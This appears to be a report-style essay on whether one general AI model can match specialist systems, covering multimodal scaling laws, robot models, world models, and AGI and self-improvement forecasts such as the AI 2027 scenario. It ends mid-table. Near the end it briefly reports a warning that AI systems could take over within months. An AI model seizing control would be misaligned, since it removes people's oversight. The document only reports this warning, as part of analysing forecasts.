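To test whether one model can hold many skills without loss, researchers would have to compare it with specialists that used the same total amount of computing. Suppose five specialists each use 100 units. A unified model of the same size as each specialist could then train on all five fields with 500 units. If it matched every specialist, combining the fields would have caused no loss. If it matched them with only 300 units, training on some fields must have helped it learn others, and if it needed 700, training on some fields would have hindered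 learning others.

The 500 units would have to cover everything used to make a model. For a distilled model, that includes the specialists' training as well as its own. The models should also have the same limits when they answer, because longer thinking could otherwise mask a weakness in the unified model.

A test that includes only versions of the same language model can show whether combining them causes a loss. To test whether a general model can replace the best specialists, researchers would need to include systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold.

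To measure transfer, the researchers would leave out one field at a time, train the unified model on the other four and test it on the fifth. A score well above the original model's, and close to the missing specialist's, would suggest the model had learned something general. Gato's four held-out tasks and the Guru experiments come closest to this, but Gato's test was small, and the models in the Guru study had already seen plenty of maths and code. At least one of the left-out fields would need to be new to the model, such as a set of games the researchers invent after its training ends.

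## Does integration reach images, sound and physical action?

Mathematics, code and chess moves can all be written as text. A general model that also processes images and sound and controls a robot has to handle other kinds of data, and training on them could make it somewhat worse at language.

### Two ways to build a multimodal model

The common method joins a finished language model to a vision encoder, a network that has already learned to summarise images as lists of numbers. A small connecting layer converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words, and the developer then trains the combined system on images with text. This takes little compute, but the encoder's earlier training has already fixed which details of an image reach the language model.

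The alternative is native training, in which a developer trains a network on every kind of data from the beginning. In the simplest design, a single transformer with no vision encoder processes words and small squares of each image together, much as Gato did.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls that design early fusion. In late fusion, the model processes each kind of data in a separate part before combining them. A developer can train either design natively, so the architecture and the starting point are separate choices.

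### Why Google trained Gemini on everything

Google trained Gemini to be multimodal from the start because Hassabis wanted "a world model, not just a language model". He told the journalist Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, that a universal assistant has to understand its user's surroundings as well as language, and that a robot needs the same ability.

He told Y Combinator that this made Gemini "a little bit more difficult" at first than a text-focused model would have been. He described the difficulty to Albergotti as interference. For example, adding 10 million chess games might make a model better at chess but worse at language. Albergotti writes that the choice slowed Google at the start and made it look further behind than it was, but neither man quantified the slowdown.

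Hassabis thought Gemini would be the base for robots and smart glasses, but that biology would need specialised systems for some time because problems like AlphaFold's require their own architecture.

### A scaling law for mixed data

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues measured how much different kinds of data help or hinder each other. They ran more than 250 experiments on models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters, using seven kinds of data that included text, speech, images, code and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted all the data into tokens so that one model could learn to predict every kind.

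For a single kind of data, they used a standard formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted for each kind of data.

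When a model trains on two kinds of data in equal amounts, the formula becomes

joint L = (L₁ + L₂) ÷ 2 − C + A′ ÷ N<sup>α′</sup> + B′ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)<sup>β′</sup>

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, one for each kind of data. C is the most that training on both kinds together can reduce this loss. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two kinds, which shrinks as the model gets more parameters and more data. The constants with a prime mark are specific to that pair.

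In an invented example where C is 0.10, the two competition terms for a small model might be 0.15 and 0.03, so the joint model's loss would be 0.08 higher than the average loss of the separate models. In a much larger model with more data, the terms might fall to 0.04 and 0.02. The joint model's loss would then be 0.04 lower than the average, which means each kind of data is helping with the other.

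Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two effects cancel out the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted that reaching it with the least compute would take a model with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier, predicting better on average than separate speech and text models.

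That result was predicted in advance, but only one pair of data types was tested at that size. Smaller models had trouble learning both types at once. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the model stopped improving at speech for about 15,000 training steps. Such pauses became rarer as models grew.

### What later experiments changed

Mixing types of data now appears to help at a smaller scale than previously thought, at least for text and images. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most of them much smaller than 30 billion parameters, and found that multimodal models improve with more computing at about the same rate as text-only ones. Early and late fusion performed about equally well with the same amount of computing, though early fusion was slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory.

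Both designs in that comparison were trained from scratch, so it doesn't test Google's decision to include every kind of data from the beginning. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing it by comparing a model whose training included images throughout with one trained only on text for the first 60%. The model trained with images throughout did better even on language, which is surprising if images mainly take capacity away from words.

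Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated the price of adding images. They asked how much more computing a model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model does:

| Image tokens for every 100 text tokens | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 9.8% |
| 30 | 16.9% |

If the images had taught the model nothing about text, the last row would be 30%. The images therefore replaced about a tenth of the text training. The figures come from fitted curves, and the largest model used only 3 billion parameters at a time, so the results could differ for a model the size of Gemini.

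Wu and colleagues also found transfer from images to words. Models trained on images were better at written questions about mazes and maps, even though the questions contained no pictures. The advantage was slight in the smallest models and grew with size.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding text improved a model's image generation, while adding images or video barely changed its predictions of text. Captioned images made those predictions slightly worse, but the researchers suspect the wording of the captions was the cause, since video without text did no harm.

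They also compared broad training with training on a single skill. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images, plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images, beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images alone.

Tong and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts model whose experts specialized by kind of data. Most handled mainly text, some handled mainly images, and the later layers had more that handled both. The same experts were active when the model described images and when it generated them. This suggests that a router can separate images from text, though it may not separate subjects such as biology and history.

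The amount of data may matter less than whether the data come in matching pairs. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained a model on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add the digit in a picture to the digit in a recording and give the last digit of the sum, which requires both. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings never improved performance on this task, however many the researchers added.

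Even matching pairs had no effect until there were enough of them. The model needed at least about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures in total, counting repeats. With ten passes through the data, it therefore needed 4,000 pairs, while with 40 passes, 2,900 were enough. When all the pairs came at the start of training, the model learned to add the digits but later lost the ability.

These were small models that chose from fixed lists of answers. If large models behave the same way, that is a problem for robotics, because the internet has plenty of video but very little of it comes with a record of the exact movements that produced the events shown.

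### Using a computer by sight

Operating a computer is the easiest kind of action to test. In the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, a model carries out tasks by working from what is on the screen. In the June 2026 paper that introduced the benchmark, the best model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Later scores that include partial credit are much higher, but they measure the share of requirements met rather than the share of tasks completed. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each of them 92% of the time, it will average 92% in partial credit but complete the whole task only 19% of the time. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a flight booking with one wrong date is of little use to the person who asked for it.

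Acting on a computer is also easier than acting in the physical world. The screen usually stays the same until the model acts, and many mistakes can be undone, whereas a robot can't undo breaking a glass.

### From words to movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the positions of a robot's joints and an instruction, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. Gato had already controlled a robot arm by writing movements as tokens. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 used the same method with a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it could use that knowledge to handle objects missing from its robot data. The Open X-Embodiment project, also in 2023, pooled recordings from many laboratories and showed that data from one type of robot could help another.

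*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a single trained model that controls three quite different machines: ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot; a pair of Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid. Google tested it on 230 tasks. For fairness, the team ran competing models in turn on the same robot. They scored the models mostly by how far they got through each task.

Some skills carried over from one robot to another. ALOHA could do tasks that appeared only in the Franka data, and the humanoid could do tasks that appeared only in ALOHA's. Versions of the model trained on a single robot did poorly on such tasks. Data from other robots helped the humanoid most, because it had little data of its own. Simply adding such data did less for ALOHA, which already had a lot. A new training method that aligned the robots' movements increased the benefit, but less for the humanoid, whose body is the most different.

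Google left its earlier specialist models for the Franka arms and the humanoid out of the comparison because those models could do little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of flexibility, but the comparison therefore does not show whether the new model could match them at those tasks.

The full system still has two parts. A version of Gemini makes the plan and calls the action model as a tool for each step. If a user asks it to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can check the weather forecast and select a rain jacket, and the action model then generates the movements to pick it up. One company trained both parts from the same general model, so the system combines absorption and tool use.

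### Physical Intelligence's general model

The company Physical Intelligence makes the boldest claim for a general robot model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model built on one of Google's small open models. About 4 billion parameters process language and images, and a smaller network of 860 million produces the robot's movements.

Robot data vary a lot in quality, and a model that imitates everything may learn an average of good and bad technique. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. These labels let the model learn from failures without copying them, because an operator can ask the working robot for fast, high-quality movements without mistakes.

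Ai and colleagues report three results that bear on integration:

- **Matching specialists:** π0.7 did difficult jobs such as operating an espresso machine about as well as models that had extra reinforcement learning for those particular jobs.
- **Changing robots:** It folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no laundry in its training data. It did about as well as expert human operators who were controlling that robot remotely and trying the task for the first time.
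- **Combining skills:** It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar task, by following spoken-style instructions one step at a time. The company can then use the coaching to train the planning part, so that the robot does the task alone.

Only the first result would support the claim that a general model can match specialists. But the company ran the tests itself, and the specialists were other robot-learning models, not purpose-built machines such as industrial coffee machines.

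### General robot models against specialists

Other comparisons favour the specialists. *DM0* (2026) compares specialist and general versions of one model on RoboChallenge, which tests four types of real robot on tasks such as plugging in a network cable. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trains a robot hand to handle ten objects, including a can and a box of sugar. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compares π0.5, an earlier general model from Physical Intelligence, with ACT, a smaller model that learns only from demonstrations of the tasks it will be tested on. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares one model trained on 100 tasks with a set of models that were each trained on some of them.

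| Success rate | Specialists | General model |
|---|---|---|
| *DM0*, four types of robot | 62.0% | 37.3% |
| *UniDex-ViTac*, ten objects | 94.3% | 68.3% |
| *Colosseum V2*, one arm | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| *Colosseum V2*, two arms | 44.5% | 12.6% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 100 tasks | 40.6% | 27.2% |

Several of these gaps have other possible causes. The robot-hand specialists received exact information about the object, while the general model received only the kind of sensor data a real robot would have. In the test with 100 tasks, the researchers used earlier results to choose which specialist would handle each task. ACT and π0.5 had different training settings, and π0.5 may have needed more demonstrations because it is larger.

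The robot-hand experiment also includes a much fairer comparison, in which both approaches got the same total practice. Each of the ten specialists got 1,000 rounds, and a single network with the same settings and the same kind of information got 10,000 rounds across all ten objects. The specialists averaged 94.3% in their final tests, while the single network had reached only 56.0% by the end of training.

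A general model trained on the specialists' successful attempts did better, at 68.3%, even though it had less information about the objects. Distillation therefore helped, as it does with language models, but it lost much more of the specialists' skill than it does with those models.

The table doesn't show one advantage of general training, which is that π0.5 coped better than ACT when the testers changed what the robot saw or how it had to move. ACT might suit a factory that keeps everything in the same place, but a home robot would need more of π0.5's flexibility.

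None of these comparisons includes π0.7. It may have closed the gap, or Physical Intelligence may have tested it on tasks that suited it. General robot models are improving quickly, since DM0's general version had already scored 37.3% on RoboChallenge, compared with 17.7% for π0.5.

### World models and simulated practice

A robot learns slowly because it has to practise in real time and can break things. A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually in response to an action, so it might let the robot practise in simulation instead.

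Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move through it with a keyboard. It produces each image as the user moves, without a conventional graphics program. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hassabis said that the model had learned how things behave from millions of videos and some data from game engines. In one demonstration, a user painted marks on a wall, looked away and looked back, and the marks were still there.

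At the time, Genie 3 could keep a scene consistent for "a minute or two", which is less time than it takes to clear up a kitchen. It also predicts pictures, which don't show how hard a robot should grip a wet glass.

Google DeepMind has placed SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent that follows instructions in video games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. These worlds give an agent an almost unlimited supply of places to practise. But better play in them helps robotics only if the skills carry over to the real world, which has to be tested separately.

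Gemini Omni, which Google announced at its 2026 developer conference, turns real videos into surreal ones on request. Semafor presents it as a step towards models that understand the physical world. Hassabis told Semafor that an AGI would almost certainly need to plan in pictures as well as words. He also said Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, was testing models that would give cars a kind of "imagination" for dangerous situations. These are plans and early tests, and no published results show that the cars drive better.

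Some measurements suggest that learning to predict video helps with action. Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict a robot's next camera view from four frames and a movement written as text. To plan a route, software uses the model to test sequences of eight movements and looks for one whose predicted final view resembles the goal.

Replacing half of the navigation data with ordinary video made the planned routes more accurate. In another experiment, navigation made up just 1% of the training data, and the model did nearly as well as it did with much more. But the test compared the planned routes with routes that robots had recorded, so it doesn't show how well a robot would have followed them. The model also generated suitable views in response to commands such as "get out of the shadow!", but this was a demonstration rather than a scored test.

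π0.7 uses a world model while it controls a real robot. Given an instruction such as "open the fridge door", the world model draws what the cameras should see a few moments later, with the gripper on the handle. The action model then tries to bring about that scene. Ai and colleagues say these pictures make the robot better at following instructions and handling new situations. This is the most direct link so far between a world model and better physical action, but it comes from generating goals rather than from practising inside a simulated world.

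Ordinary simulators already save work in testing. Google ran more than 90% of its test episodes for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in a physics simulator, which it had adjusted until models ranked in much the same order as they did on real robots. Google still used real robots for the comparisons it published.

### Where the three claims hold

The coverage claim holds for perception. One model can learn from text, images and video with a modest loss in language performance, and the 2023 speech experiment suggests that sound can be added. The combination claim has some support, since images improved answers to written questions about mazes. The level claim is less certain because these experiments mostly compared multimodal models with each other or with text-only models, not with the best specialist programs for reading X-rays or transcribing speech.

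In simulated settings, general models cover many games and computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Specialized systems still perform best in many other cases, including Gato's Atari games and the robot hand, and a score of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is far from reliable office work. There is less evidence that agents combine what they learn in different simulated worlds.

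General models only partly cover physical action. One model can run three types of robot and take on many household tasks, but mostly under the supervision of the company that built it. The air fryer task is a promising example of combining skills. π0.7's results suggest that general models can match specialist ones, but most published comparisons suggest otherwise. Hassabis himself expects factories and laboratories to keep using robots built for particular jobs.

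To settle the question of level, an independent group would have to choose the tasks and test π0.7, or whatever general model is best by then, against a specialist for each task. Both models would need the same robots, sensors and total amount of training data and computing, and the group would count only fully completed tasks. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 85% one would take roughly 700 attempts by each model, at the usual statistical standards.

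The group should then move the robots to new homes and add tasks that were not in the general model's training. If the general model performed as well as the specialists on familiar tasks, the level claim would hold for those tasks. If it could also do the new tasks without coaching, while the specialists needed fresh training, that would be good evidence that it was combining skills.

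## When integration was and is expected

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI, not for when one general system will combine the skills of narrow systems. A model could match good professionals at every desk job and still lose to Stockfish, and a company could connect all its specialist programs to a model that isn't trustworthy enough to do a job. Only a few forecasts start from narrow superhuman skills and describe a path from them to a general system.

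### Many senses, or just scale

One of them is GESDA's *Multimodal AI*, an entry in the technology radar of a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific breakthroughs. GESDA's starting point is that AI researchers used to work with one type of data at a time, and that this produced superhuman results in narrow areas such as recognising objects, recognising speech and playing games. It expects more flexible AI to combine several types of data, as people and animals combine their senses, and it describes three horizons:

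- **In 5 years**, AI that works with text and images automates a wide range of office tasks and entirely disrupts the knowledge industry. It makes long videos that look human-made. A shortage of data holds back other modalities, so developers turn to synthetic data.
- **In 10 years**, better algorithms and a push to collect data add more modalities. Systems gain some grasp of physical concepts and social dynamics. In-context learning and episodic memory may emerge, which would open a path to AGI.
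- **In 25 years**, general systems understand the world through many streams of data, and specialist systems use whichever streams suit their task.

GESDA's entry is undated, but it describes chatbots that analyse images as the latest kind, which suggests it was written in 2023 or 2024. The first horizon would then fall around 2028 or 2029. Part of what GESDA expected by then came early, since leading models already work with text and images together. The expected shortage of data also matches the state of robotics. Nobody can check the prediction of "entirely disrupted", because GESDA doesn't say how to measure it.

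In-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt, is clearly misplaced in the 10-year horizon, because GPT-3 could do it in 2020 with text alone. The forecast for episodic memory, the record of particular past events, is better. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories when Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it in 2025.

GESDA expects specialist systems to still exist alongside general ones at its 25-year horizon. So even a forecast that starts from narrow superhuman skills doesn't predict that they will all end up in one system.

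When DeepMind released Gato in May 2022, Nando de Freitas, a research director there and one of Gato's authors, made a much bolder claim. He wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that it was all about scale now. He wanted models that were bigger, safer and cheaper to run, as well as smarter memory, more modalities and more inventive data. Some of those are research problems that more chips alone can't solve, although people often repeat his claim as if only size was missing.

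Gary Marcus replied within days in an essay, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He argued that systems like Gato used huge amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence. They mixed impressive answers with absurd ones, and he didn't think making them larger would fix this.

Neither man gave a date or a test, so their predictions can be graded only roughly. De Freitas was right that larger models and more modalities would take the field a long way. But the developers of the best systems of 2026 started from language models rather than scaling up Gato, and they added a lot of reinforcement learning, which Gato didn't use. Memory is still a problem. Marcus was right about reliability, which DeepMind's co-founder still listed as unsolved four years later. But Marcus was too pessimistic about how much unreliable systems would achieve in the meantime, including new mathematics.

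### Hassabis's dates

Demis Hassabis has named dates often enough to show how one expert's view has changed. (In August 2026 he handed over the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.)

In the September 2025 interview in The Singju Post, he expected AGI in five to ten years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he gave the same range in December. By the spring he was giving Y Combinator a date of 2030 "or something like this". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that in May 2026 he still expected AGI in about 2030 but thought 2029 was possible. In a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026), he gave 2030, plus or minus a year. Most recently, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he expects AGI within two to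 three years.

| When he spoke | What he expected | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| Second half of 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

In about a year, the early end of his range moved forward by about two years and the late end by about six.

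Hassabis told Mint that by AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He has also proposed a test that Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. As he described it in 2025, researchers would give a system only what people knew in 1901 and see whether it came up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Another of his tests is whether a system can invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go. If he still holds AGI to these tests, his latest forecast implies that a machine will pass them by about 2029.

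He told Y Combinator that four things were still missing:

- **Continual learning**, the ability to go on learning after training has finished.
- **Long-term reasoning**, which present systems can't yet sustain well enough.
- **Some aspects of memory.** Developers currently put everything into the context window, the text and other data a model can consider at once, including things that are unimportant or wrong. A million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video.
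- **Consistency.** In 2025 he called it "nonsense" to describe chatbots as PhD-level intelligences, because they could still fail at school maths or simple counting.

At that video rate, an assistant that watched its user's life for 16 hours a day would collect about 1.4 billion tokens a month. Storing them might be feasible, but Hassabis points out that finding the right ones for a particular decision also takes resources.

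None of the four missing capabilities is a narrow superhuman skill. Stockfish doesn't learn from its last match, and AlphaFold doesn't need to remember earlier proteins, so connecting them to Gemini wouldn't add these capabilities. Methods from narrow systems might help more. DeepMind's early Atari program stored successful stretches of play and trained on them repeatedly, an idea based on how the brain seems to replay memories during sleep. Hassabis compares current attempts to do something similar in language models to duct tape.

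He thought existing techniques might be enough with incremental improvements, and put the chance that one or two big new ideas were needed at about 50–50. In September 2025 he had said he would bet that one or two breakthroughs were still missing. His view on this changed much less than his dates did. He told Axios that he had shortened his forecast because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to the progress of agents. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but outsiders can't easily check it, and he also admitted choosing provocative words to make governments and economists hurry.

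His talk at Stanford suggests, unexpectedly, that general research could have contributed to specialist systems rather than the other way round. Ideally, he would have had scientists build AGI slowly in a shared research centre like CERN, with AGI arriving perhaps ten years later than it now will. In the meantime, they would have used parts of that work to build more specialist systems like AlphaFold.

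Two other forecasts from late 2026 give even shorter timelines but are much vaguer. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, which does not report how he defined it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with the words "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), objects that Benaich did not define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the forecast. Benaich does grade his own predictions every year, and of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

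### Two questions that require one system

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by fixing the tests in advance. It asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" one will. Each question requires a single system to pass four very different tests:

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch it out |
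| Score at least 90% on sentences that need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the maths sections of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
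| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robot hands |

The rules also exclude a bundle of separate programs. The system has to be unified enough, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. A language model that called a separate Atari program but could not explain what that program was doing would probably not count. This requirement makes the two questions the closest thing to a public forecast of integration, at least for coverage.

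Requiring everything at once pushes the date back. Suppose each of the four tests is 90% likely to fall by a certain year. If the tests are independent, the chance that one system passes all of them is

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66

If a system that can pass one test can pass them all, the chance of passing all of them is 90%. If failing one test made failing the others less likely, the chance could be as low as 60%. Someone who thinks that abilities rise together should therefore give an earlier date than someone who thinks each needs separate work, even if they agree on the chance of passing each test.

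However, the hardest test matters most. If three of the tests are each 97% likely to be passed by some year and the robot test is only 50% likely, the chance of passing all four is about 46% if the tests are independent, and can't exceed 50% even if they aren't. The forecast date for "general AI" therefore depends largely on robotics, where general models are still unreliable.

On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus community's median date was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. In a June copy of the site's question list, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from November 2026 to March 2032. The betting site Manifold has a copy of the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where the expected year was 2036. An expected year is an average, so a few very late guesses can pull it well past the median.

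Oddly, the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later while AI has improved. With 1,581 forecasters, Metaculus gave a median of 14 October 2026, which has already passed. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), with 1,674 forecasters, gave April 2027. The median had moved to June 2028 by the following June, and it moved two months later still by late July.

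The detailed rules probably explain some of this. They allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web may have seen hundreds. The Loebner contest no longer runs. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that *Montezuma's Revenge* may no longer be a serious obstacle, but somebody still has to run all four tests on one system under the stated conditions. The median may by now partly reflect how likely forecasters think it is that anyone will do so.

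### The coder that builds the rest

Another route is for an AI system to become superhuman at building AI and then build the general system. This route doesn't require combining specialist systems.

The mathematician I. J. Good used the term *intelligence explosion* for what would follow once machines could improve themselves. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create such machines within thirty years, by 2023, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts.

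*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, turned the idea into a timetable:

1. **Superhuman coder (March 2027).** The system does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. AI research now moves about five times as fast as it would with people alone.
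2. **Superhuman AI researcher (August 2027).** The system also does the rest of the mental work, such as choosing which experiments to run. The multiplier rises to about 25.
3. **Superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027).** The system is far better than the best human researcher, and the multiplier reaches about 250.
4. **Artificial superintelligence (around the end of 2027).** The system is much better than the best people at every mental task.

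The gaps are short because of the multipliers on research speed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that human researchers alone would need about four years to get from the first step to the second. At five times the normal speed, that would take about ten months, and at 25 times, about two months. The scenario allows five months because the speed rises along the way. They estimated the next gap at 19 years of human work, which takes about three months in the scenario.

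The first step is narrow only in a loose sense, because the systems in the scenario are general language models whose strongest skill is coding, rather than single-purpose programs like Stockfish. The scenario also has no role for existing superhuman specialists. Neither chess nor protein folding helps with AI research, and a system at the last step could presumably build any specialist it needed.

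The group's forecasts have since moved back and forth. Its December 2025 model predicted the full automation of coding several years later than its original forecast. Jason Lee reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo predicted the "automated coder", able to do an AI laboratory's coding in place of its staff, for 2028. The group then moved its forecasts earlier again after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the group's new view and gives the superhuman AI researcher a slightly under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, which implies that the group now thinks it more likely than not.

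Mowshowitz considers it a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the default. He thinks many of the recent changes are overdue corrections by people who hadn't believed the companies' reports of their own progress. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

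### How much of the research AI does now

The companies' own figures show fast progress on the first step. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude produced more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported, on a broader measure, that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figures, and no outsider has repeated them.

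OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

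Google gives a similar account, but without numbers. In May, Hassabis told Axios that systems weren't yet getting better on their own, and he called the help that coding agents give engineers "soft self-improvement". By the end of November, his successor, Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's models, although people still oversee the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

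All three companies have a commercial interest in these claims. The best independent check is a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

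Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show the difference between the first and second steps of *AI 2027*. The agents had the engineering skill but couldn't judge what would make a convincing result. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to teach that judgement easily, because no program can check whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

The percentages also say less about speed than they seem to. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

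1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating 26% of the work would speed up research by a factor of 1.35, which is useful but far short of five. Having AI write 80% of the code would give a factor of five only if research consisted entirely of coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, the factor is about 1.7, and less if someone has to review the code.

| Speed-up in *AI 2027* | Share of the work that must take no time |
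|---|---|
| 5 times | 80% |
| 25 times | 96% |
| 250 times | 99.6% |

To reach the later steps, developers would have to shorten almost everything that remains, including the hours when large training runs occupy the chips. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a better researcher might need fewer experiments to learn the same thing. It also treats the AI-led share as fixed, although that share grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

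Whether the process then keeps accelerating depends on how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first improved generation takes a year to build. If each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, ten generations take a little over three years. If the models' help only offsets the growing difficulty of the research, they take ten years. If the difficulty grows slightly faster than the help, so that each generation takes 10% longer, they take about 16. It is hard to tell from today's measurements which case applies. Mowshowitz also warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date dramatically. Exame reported in September on a paper by more than 20 researchers in which some tentative extrapolations had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

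### Panels and surveys

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Jason Lee summarises its definition of AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert expected this in 2050. The superforecasters on the panel, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

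Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40%. The year by which the panel would consider AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group, put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the answers as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that machines could do the same for every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. The date for tasks had already come forward by 13 years since the previous year's survey, and the 2023 survey predates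 the reasoning models that began with o1.

Recent experience favours people with shorter timelines, at least over short periods. Benjamin Todd, who made a widely read case for taking AGI by 2030 seriously in March 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but, like Todd himself, had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had mostly expected it to be a little faster. Todd suggests that if they promised something in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18. The Forecasting Research Institute has also acknowledged that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

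Applying Todd's rule to AGI would widen Hassabis's estimate from two to three years to two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. That goes well beyond the evidence, because Todd scored forecasts that had come due within 18 months. A forecaster could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about AGI if the last few missing abilities turn out to be hard to achieve.

### What each date refers to

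| Who | What has to be achieved | Must it be one integrated system? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
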